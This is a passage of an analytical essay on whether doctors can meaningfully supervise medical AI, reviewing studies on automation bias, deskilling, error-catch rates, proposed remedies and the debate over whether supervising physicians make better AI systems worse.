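The three groups of radiologists performed almost the same when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that checked only those cases couldn't tell which radiologists would catch its errors. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Real software errs much less often than the AI in this study, so the figures don't predict what would happen in a screening clinic. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training protected doctors against automation bias in breast imaging, though it tested only 20 residents, on written cases.

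The experiments described so far involve errors of commission, in which the doctor follows wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no warning. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of omission with ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result may help explain why radiologists in Córdoba overlooked 13 cancers in images that the software had sent them to read.

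Some results are more encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice turned a correct judgement wrong 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong one correct 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the new errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often the pathologists gave in to bad advice.

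A trial with real patients also found no sign that doctors copied the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of doctors who didn't, and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But these doctors saw the patients in person. A supervisor who reads 100 transcripts a day has much less information to check the AI's account against.

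Doctors can also be misled by wrong advice they believe comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and were misled about equally in both cases. A senior doctor who signs off a trainee's diagnosis presumably faces the same risk.

### When the AI shows its reasons

Explanations of the AI's output did little to restore clinicians' accuracy in Jabbour's study, where some clinicians saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

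Citations have a more complicated effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, which answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own.

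With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In 48 cases, the most revealing ones for supervision, the physician started out right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where a source seemed to support it.

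These physicians did check the evidence, but a source that looked relevant persuaded them. The numbers are small, and physicians may have found sources more convincing on questions where they already had doubts. The pattern is still worrying because citations are meant to make checking easier. As models improve, they will make fewer errors but support them with more plausible evidence, so doctors could catch a smaller share of the errors even if they try just as hard.

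The format of the AI's explanation also affects whether doctors catch its errors. In an experiment with 101 American radiologists, described in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning gives doctors more claims to check against the scan than a list of plausible diagnoses does. For example, a step may mention a shadow that isn't there.

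### Whether doctors lose the skill they need

A supervisor must be able to recognise mistakes, and doctors who rely on AI may lose some of that ability. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

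The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Sánchez mentions changes over time, the season and the mix of patients. How doctors chose patients for the software could matter particularly. Once the centres had it, doctors used it in only some examinations, and if they tended to use it on patients who seemed likelier to have growths, the rate in the remaining patients would fall without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but that wouldn't remove every such difference. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in all four centres, by very different amounts. The number of cancers found didn't fall (six before and eight after), but these numbers are too small to settle much.

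A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients at first, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

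In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds fell by 31%. The Norwegian result casts doubt on a lasting loss of that size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, and the two studies counted different growths.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might wear off once doctors stop using the software. If so, doctors could regain their skill when a hospital's system breaks down for a month, but a supervising doctor, who works with the AI every day, would never have such a break.

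Other studies give evidence against deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues. Doctors' detection rates without the software held steady after it was introduced, and the best doctors improved faster, though doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better.

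How trainees use AI probably matters more than whether they use it. Bihorac describes a Chinese study of fourth-year medical students. A week after losing access to their tools, the students were given one difficult case. Of those whose AI had only prompted them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% got the diagnosis right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

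The evidence for deskilling is therefore mixed, and it comes mostly from one procedure. But even a small loss of skill would matter more for a supervisor than for a doctor who uses AI as an aid, because the hospital employs the supervisor only to catch the AI's errors. A supervisor who has lost some skill will still approve the AI's correct decisions, so the loss shows only when the AI is wrong.

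The loss of skill would also be hard to notice. A doctor who can no longer spot the AI's mistakes will overrule it less often, but overrides would also fall if the AI improved, so a hospital that tracks only overrides couldn't tell which had happened. Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit both override rates and doctors' unassisted skill. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fear that automating the easy cases will make expertise decline.

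Regular practice without AI might prevent this while only slightly reducing the number of patients a doctor covers. The doctor in the worked example covered 107 patients a day by reviewing every case. Working one day in ten without AI would lower the average to about 100, but nobody knows whether that would be enough practice.

### What real oversight requires

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in npj Digital Medicine in 2026 that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they say such oversight requires the clinician to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026) makes a similar point about patients' rights in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, arguing that a clinician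 must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the AI's decisions.

The conditions take very different amounts of a doctor's time to meet. The time needed to acquire knowledge is mostly fixed, however many cases the doctor reviews. A 20-hour course, spread over the 20,000 cases that a doctor might review in a year, adds less than four seconds to each. But a general course can't teach where a particular system fails. Radiologists in Córdoba would have benefited from knowing that the software missed cancers more often in tomosynthesis than in ordinary mammograms. Somebody has to collect such facts, and do so again after each update.

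Time to assess outputs, by contrast, is a cost that recurs with every patient, and higher daily targets easily erode it.

Overruling the AI often takes time. If a doctor can approve a decision with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the software makes agreeing easier, whatever the hospital's policy is. A hospital could easily fix this by asking for a short reason either way.

Supervising doctors can intervene with little extra effort when they must approve the AI's decisions in advance, though even with this arrangement g-AMIE's overseers could not phone the patient. If doctors review decisions afterwards, someone must be free to reach the patient or the pharmacy in time.

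Where these conditions are missing, a process can formally have a human in the loop and still "remain substantively machine-led", according to *Beyond Automation*. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?* in The Lancet, goes further and calls human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". The planted-error experiments support that description for quick approval of drafted messages, but they don't show that doctors would do as badly with enough time and a decision they could check.

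### The "superhuman" burden

Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins University's business school, and two co-authors write that assistive AI risks placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", as quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Doctors are supposed to rely on AI to reduce errors, and also to know when it is wrong. They can fail by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and people tend to hold them responsible if the patient is harmed.

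Urging doctors to be more suspicious would reduce the first kind of failure and probably increase the second. Reducing both requires doctors to tell the AI's good decisions from its bad ones, which takes information that one doctor rarely has. A doctor who encounters one error a day and notices a third of them will notice perhaps seven in a month, too few to reveal a pattern. A hospital can pool cases from all its doctors and check what happened to the patients. Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to do roughly this, and to provide checklists and simulated practice. Their proposals are sensible, but they had not tested them.

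### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having doctors reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's has produced disappointing results so far. The suggestion is popular, and Bihorac reports that a review in JAMA Internal Medicine recommends it. Its appeal is that a doctor who has committed to an answer should notice when the AI disagrees.

In a trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 American physicians worked through written cases. Reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. Both arrangements produced higher scores than conventional resources did, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Seeing the physician's answer also influenced the AI. When it had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with 3% when it went first.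 A doctor seeking an independent second opinion would therefore often have received their own opinion back. Software could easily prevent this by hiding the doctor's answer from the AI.

In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. The physicians in the CORA study had also answered first, and most still gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to contradict it. A doctor who works out each case independently also does most of the work that the AI was meant to save. Answering first therefore suits a ten-second decision, such as rating a heart sound, much better than a consultation.

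Warnings about doubtful answers have worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in AI and suggestions from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six suggestions again contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each suggestion, which three language models from different families had produced. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

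This is the most promising of the tested remedies, partly because a traffic light takes a second to read. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. It also used errors the researchers had inserted, which other models may detect more easily than mistakes that all models tend to make. A green light beside a wrong answer might make doctors trust that answer even more. The remedy also hands part of the supervision to other AI systems, so the doctor's catch rate depends on theirs.

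Hospitals could also plant errors as a routine check, much as airports add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of luggage. A hospital could add one false case to every 100 real ones, tell the doctor afterwards, and make sure that no false decision reached a patient. After 50 such cases, it would know that doctor's catch rate to within about 14 percentage points, while adding 1% to the doctor's reviewing. The experiments above did not test whether regular planting keeps doctors alert, but the measurement alone would be valuable, because few hospitals can have any idea what share of errors their supervisors catch.

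### The price of a real check

AI-drafted messages to patients are hard to supervise both quickly and effectively. In Biro's experiment, doctors let most of the faulty drafts through. Doctors who correct drafts thoroughly may save no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which concluded that editing AI drafts could take longer than writing the replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more to read.

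Longer reviews might catch more of the AI's errors, but they would leave doctors less time for consultations. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If doctors spend three minutes reviewing each case and catch one error in three, they catch 33 errors in 500 hours. Suppose nine-minute reviews would catch 67. They would take 1,500 hours, which is about 30 extra hours for each of the 34 additional errors caught. Doctors could have used the extra 1,000 hours for 4,000 full consultations of 15 minutes. With one case in ten escalated, supervised AI would let doctors handle 1.4 times as many cases as they could with full consultations alone, down from 3.3 times with the shorter reviews.

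If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, catching each additional error would take only about three hours, and the longer review would be much easier to justify. Thorough supervision therefore catches the most errors per hour when the AI is often wrong, but such an AI also saves the least time. When the AI is rarely wrong, the hospital would do better to reserve long reviews for the cases most likely to contain errors, if it can reliably identify them.

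A doctor's quick approval can't make a dangerous AI safe. If an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases is too risky to use alone, it is probably still too risky with a doctor who catches a third of its errors, because errors would remain in almost 7% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the same doctor lowers the error rate only to about 0.7%, so most of the patients' safety comes from the AI. Anyone who proposes that one doctor supervise hundreds of consultations a day therefore has to show that the AI is nearly safe enough without the doctor.

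## Whether a supervising doctor makes a better AI worse

A doctor who can change an AI's wrong decisions can also change its correct ones. If checking did no harm, even a doctor who caught only a third of the AI's errors would seem better than no doctor. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA that as AI improves, supervising doctors will do more harm by changing correct decisions than they prevent by catching errors.

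According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors hold that language models already surpass doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests within a budget, recommending treatment, and managing some chronic diseases, such as diabetes and osteoarthritis. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, they expect it also to beat doctors who use AI. Keeping people "in (or on) the loop" would then make results worse, whether they approve the AI's decisions beforehand or review them afterward.

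They forecast that AI good enough to work autonomously will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Three weeks later, Emanuel and Baker-Butler left out "maybe many" when they titled a piece *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel 2026). Even systems that are ready may not be in use. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that regulators, courts and insurers must first settle who approves such systems, who is liable for them and who pays, and that none of this is in place.

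The article includes substantial caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulations, and a few studies since 2024 found that doctors matched or beat AI, for example in diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Language models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail, and robots can't deliver babies or perform surgery by themselves. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the article also exempts radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

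Two of the four authors would profit if they were right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, which is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss the argument for this reason alone. The authors' interests matter more in their choice of which studies to count. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. That was reasonable, but one of their own most striking results comes from GPT-4, which is also long out of date.

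### How often a doctor can afford to be wrong

Whether supervision improves accuracy depends on three numbers:

supervised accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, w is the wrongful override rate (the share of the AI's correct decisions that the doctor changes to wrong ones), and c is the catch rate. The first term of the sum covers the correct decisions that the doctor leaves unchanged, and the second covers the wrong ones that the doctor corrects.

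Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor spoils 5% of the AI's correct decisions and fixes 40% of its errors. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors the doctor fixes | Errors the doctor adds | Accuracy with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,200 | 350 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 800 | 400 | 84% |
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 40 | 495 | 94.45% |

The doctor is equally skilled and careful in every row, but goes from greatly improving accuracy to considerably reducing it, because a better AI makes fewer errors for the doctor to correct and more correct decisions that the doctor could wrongly change. With these rates, the doctor stops helping once the AI is about 89% accurate.

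The previous section's estimates of how many errors get past a supervisor assumed that w was zero. If a doctor catches a third of a 99% accurate AI's errors but also overturns one correct decision in 200, the review raises the error rate from 1% to almost 1.2%.

Emanuel made the same point to Southwick about an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who caught 40% of its errors would improve on it only if they wrongly overruled fewer than about one in 2,500 of its correct decisions, and few people are that consistent at anything.

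Under the formula, a doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful, because supervision raises accuracy whenever the doctor's changes fix more decisions than they spoil. Suppose a doctor who would get 80% of cases right alone supervises an AI that gets 90% right, and overrules it in only 3% of cases. If two-thirds of these changes fix a wrong decision and the rest spoil a right one, accuracy rises to 91%. The claim in JAMA is therefore an empirical one about how doctors behave when they can overrule a better system. It might be true of most doctors but not of those who know exactly where the system fails.

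### Errors that matter more than others

The formula counts every error equally, although an unnecessary blood test is much less serious than a missed heart attack. Suppose the 90% accurate AI makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, and 100 of them are dangerous. The doctor fixes 400 errors, including 80 dangerous ones, and adds 450, including 20 dangerous ones. Total errors rise by 50, but dangerous errors fall from 100 to 40, so most patients would want the doctor to stay.

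The opposite could also be true if doctors tend to replace a safe prescription with a riskier one they are used to. There is little evidence on this. The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE often added tests or sent patients for more urgent care, which suggests that their changes were cautious. Such changes cost money and can lead to unnecessary procedures, but they are rarely fatal.

An AI's average accuracy is also a limited guide to how dangerous its errors are. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The worst model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and a model's scores on other medical tests predicted its safety only moderately well. The more accurate of two systems could therefore make more dangerous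 errors and need more supervision.

One solution is to have doctors intervene only to prevent serious harm. If such a doctor corrected 10% of the errors of a 90% accurate AI and wrongly overrode 0.5% of its correct decisions, accuracy would rise to 90.55%. With a 99% accurate AI, the same doctor would add more errors than they removed, though the supervision might still be worthwhile if the errors removed were the deadly ones.

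### Why doctors overrule good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. Emanuel and his co-authors report that it appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. They also cite deskilling, which would lower the catch rate as doctors lost practice.

Algorithm aversion seems to conflict with the finding that doctors accept too much of what AI suggests. A doctor who approved everything would never wrongly overrule the AI and never catch its mistakes. The AI's accuracy would stay the same, and the review would waste time without harming anyone. Supervision lowers accuracy only if doctors overrule the AI fairly often, and most of the doctors in the planted-error trials did not resist it much.

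Doctors probably make both mistakes, in different circumstances. At Penda Health in Kenya, clinical officers often disregarded the AI's red warnings, although experts judged most of them sound. Those clinicians had already met the patient and made a plan when the warning appeared. The primary care doctors who let faulty messages through were looking at finished drafts they could send with a click. People may defend their own decision against a machine but accept the machine's decision when they haven't made one. If so, doctors who approve an AI's finished work would have a low wrongful override rate and a low catch rate, and would make little difference either way.

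g-AMIE's overseers are a partial exception, since they worked from finished drafts but still worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it.

### Experiments that compared people, AI and both together

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Because the experiments used different scoring, the paper expresses their results in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

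On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. People with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people were better than AI, but 0.54 worse than AI alone where AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks that show the difference. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI.

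The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they contain little about the language models that doctors use now. Their participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and Emanuel and his co-authors count at least 20 of the experiments as medical. These 106 studies are mostly older than the 83 that Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss for using old models, but their age probably matters less. The 83 measured how accurate AI is, which changes every few months, whereas the 106 tested how people respond to advice from something better than they are, which probably changes much more slowly.

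A bigger limitation is that in over 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. In the only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the task, the combination did somewhat better than either alone, but three is far too few to be sure. Some mammogram screening divides the work in a similar way, with AI clearing the easiest scans and radiologists reading the rest, and the results there were also good.

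The JAMA article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. That does not mean the teams did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes what appears to be the same review, by Liu and colleagues, and adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This weakens the case for having one doctor supervise many consultations, because the doctor saves time by taking over a finished case instead of assessing it from the start.

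### Doctors who used GPT-4

The best-known trial in this dispute, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, gave 50 American physicians six written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, hardly better than the 74% of those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two similar studies, and a fourth study aimed to improve how doctors and AI work together.

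| Study | AI model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 2024 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, 2025 | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis in a list of ten, 2025 | PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnostic reasoning with a planned workflow, 2025 | GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |

All these models are now outdated, so the figures don't show what AI or doctors would score today. The order of the columns is more informative. In every study, doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but no higher than the AI alone.

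The loss of 16 points in the first trial may be due to the questions the physicians asked GPT-4, not to doctors spoiling good decisions. The physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask, and a vague question gets a worse answer than a full description of the case. Many of them may never have seen the answer that scored 92%, whereas a doctor who supervises an AI has its complete answer on the screen.

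*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. It tested whether the AI or the physician should answer first, using the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial. Physicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own opinion and could set out where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. Their scores came within two to five points of the AI's. The difference was not significant, but the study scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so it could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

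When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their changes were also mostly improvements. The part of their score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This suggests that much of the loss in the 2024 trial was probably due to how the doctors used the software. Doctors have had far more practice since then. Southwick reports that 81% of American physicians used AI in their work by March 2026, twice the share in 2023.

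### Newer systems, tested without supervisors

Much of the remaining evidence compares AI with doctors but doesn't test the two together. In 159 simulated consultations, an early version of AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for 20 primary care doctors. Specialists gave favourable ratings to how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the doctors. As in the g-AMIE study, actors played the patients and the doctors had to type. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult published cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset.

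The most realistic of the newer comparisons, published in Science in 2026, used the unedited records of 76 real patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and attending physicians each gave a second opinion on the diagnosis at three points: when the patient arrived, when a doctor first saw them, and when they were admitted. Two other doctors rated the opinions without knowing which were the AI's.

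At arrival, o1's diagnosis was correct or very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the physicians. This was the widest gap of the three, even though the least information is available at arrival. o1 is already out of date, so the result probably understates what AI can now do with such records. But Narang (2026) points out in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment at once and who can go home. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, told Narang that the model was "watching over like a second set of eyes" and that he didn't think it could replace doctors.

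Microsoft's diagnostic system works through a case step by step and decides which tests to order. It imitates a panel of experts discussing the patient, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. A peer-reviewed study in October 2026 found it more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases, with lower estimated spending on tests, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) also reports. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives its accuracy as 83%. The JAMA article had cited a comparison on 56 difficult cases in which the system did about four times as well as doctors at 19.1% lower cost. Those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors rarely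 do when a case is this difficult.

These results help Emanuel's case by showing that AI has become better than doctors at some tasks, at least on paper. In the formula, they are evidence that a is high, but not evidence about w or c, because no doctor had the chance to change the AI's decisions. The claim that AI beats doctors who supervise AI still depends on studies of people and AI together, most of which used much older systems.

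### The 461 virtual visits

One study of real patients seems to fill this gap. Zeltzer and colleagues examined 461 online urgent care visits at K Health, where a chatbot made recommendations based on about 25 questions and the patient's medical record before the patient saw a physician. Shahriar reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that judges rated 86% of the AI's decisions as optimal or reasonable, compared with 79% of the physicians'.

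The physician and the AI disagreed at least partly in 199 visits. In 111 of these, the judges thought at least one of the two recommendations was inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse recommendation came from the physician in 71 visits and from the AI in 40. If the physicians had read the AI's advice and rejected it, this would be close to a direct measurement of supervision, with physicians preventing 40 bad decisions and causing 71.

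Emanuel and Baker-Butler treat the study this way in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They write that the physicians "had access to" the AI's recommendations, which doesn't establish that the physicians looked at them. A busy doctor may well have gone straight to the patient. If many did, the study mostly compares AI with doctors working alone and provides little evidence about what happens when a doctor reviews an AI's plan.

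The study has other weaknesses. The judges knew which recommendations were the AI's, and eight of the authors worked for K Health. In over half of the disagreements, the first two judges' ratings were so far apart that a third judge was needed, so "inadequate" ratings were often disputed. The patients mostly had simple problems, such as coughs and urinary infections.

K Health's AI also made no recommendation in 21% of otherwise eligible cases because its confidence was too low, and the researchers excluded these cases. Shahriar treats this as a flaw in the comparison, since doctors can't skip the hard patients. Withholding a recommendation is also a sensible precaution if the system can hand such patients over to a doctor. But if it handed over 21% of patients, and their consultations were as long as everyone else's, a doctor could cover at most about five times as many patients as without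 the AI, even without reviewing any of its decisions.

### Where doctors with AI did best

People and AI working together have sometimes done better than either alone, as with the pictures of birds and with the radiologists in the German mammography study. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this happens most clearly when people are still better than AI at the task, and the radiology exemption in the JAMA article fits that pattern.

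*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that a growing body of evidence favours collaboration over doctors or AI alone. For example, it cites a study in which AI drafts sped up chest X-ray reporting and helped readers find more abnormalities. Results like this show that AI helps radiologists, which Emanuel doesn't dispute. To show that radiologists help the AI, the study would need to report how well the unedited drafts performed.

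The JAMA article doesn't seem to acknowledge that its chess analogy is awkward for its argument. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, according to the article, computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. If those teams were ahead until shortly before then, people went on improving the machine's play for years after they could no longer beat it. Medicine could have a similar period, though it might be shorter because the people in the best chess teams were specialists in working with computers, and most supervising doctors won't be.

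### Who gathers the facts

Bob Wachter, the San Francisco physician, replied to the JAMA article in a newsletter post called "On Straw Men and Doormen". He agreed that AI will often outperform doctors if somebody gives it "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may even get in the way in such cases. But patients don't arrive with their facts in order, and often don't know which of their symptoms matter. Wachter thought doctors were still needed to find this out.

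A reader commenting on Prasad's post takes the objection further, though Prasad himself finds the JAMA claim entirely plausible. The reader argues that in most of these studies, an expert had already assembled the case and checked that it was true, so the participating doctors had nothing to correct. Real medical records contain mistakes that get copied for years, and the reader had seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. In a 2025 experiment that the reader cites, researchers inserted one false detail into clinical material, and language models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers.

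If this is right, the experiments underestimate the share of the AI's errors that doctors catch, since a doctor who can question and examine the patient might correct errors that come from false information. This is a serious gap in the case against supervision, but it favours a doctor who sees the patient much more than one who reads a transcript. A doctor reading a transcript has the same incomplete facts as the AI and is probably worse at reasoning from them.

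Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI can gather the facts itself. In the 159 simulated consultations, specialists also preferred AMIE's questions about past illnesses (85% favourable ratings, compared with 50% for doctors) and medicines (68% compared with 45%). MIRA, the agent that worked in a simulated hospital, chose its own questions and tests and still diagnosed more accurately than the physicians. Both results weaken the claim that AI needs a doctor to prepare the case. But AMIE's patients were actors who knew their roles, and MIRA's were programs that answered from neat discharge summaries, so neither system had to question someone who was confused, frightened or lying about how much they drank.

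Wachter now accepts that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy case into an accurate description of the problem. In his introduction to the reply, he says the disagreement is about how much else doctors contribute and how long patients will value it.

### The Oxford study of lay users

To support his point about facts, Wachter had cited a 2026 Nature Medicine study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford. Laypeople read a description of a medical case and asked a chatbot for help with it. The AI was substantially worse at diagnosing the cases this way than when it received the descriptions directly, so it appeared able to diagnose them but not to get the information it needed from the user.

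Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study". Their main criticism is that the participants weren't ill and were passing on somebody else's symptoms. In one case the description mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, but the participant told the chatbot only about a bad headache. They argue that a real patient would have said it was the worst headache ever.

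The first part of this criticism is sound. People probably describe their own pain in more detail than pain they have read about, so the study may exaggerate how much information gets lost. The second part is a guess, since some patients play down their symptoms, which is why doctors ask follow-up questions. The objection also applies to AMIE's trials, in which actors described illnesses they didn't have. Actors with a prepared role may convey the important details more reliably than either real patients or the Oxford participants.

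The study most plausibly shows that an AI can't rely on users to volunteer the right facts. This is a reason to build systems that question patients thoroughly, as AMIE does, and to test them on real patients before reducing supervision. But it is a weak reason to have a doctor approve the result, unless the doctor also talks to the patient.

### Better decisions and healthier patients

Even if AI alone makes better decisions, patients may not be healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* compares the JAMA article's evidence with decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline. Some of these measures were closely related to patients' health, but others spread widely and did little good. Ranji gives the recent example of the Kenyan trial in which AI Consult improved the ratings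 of clinicians' decisions but did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

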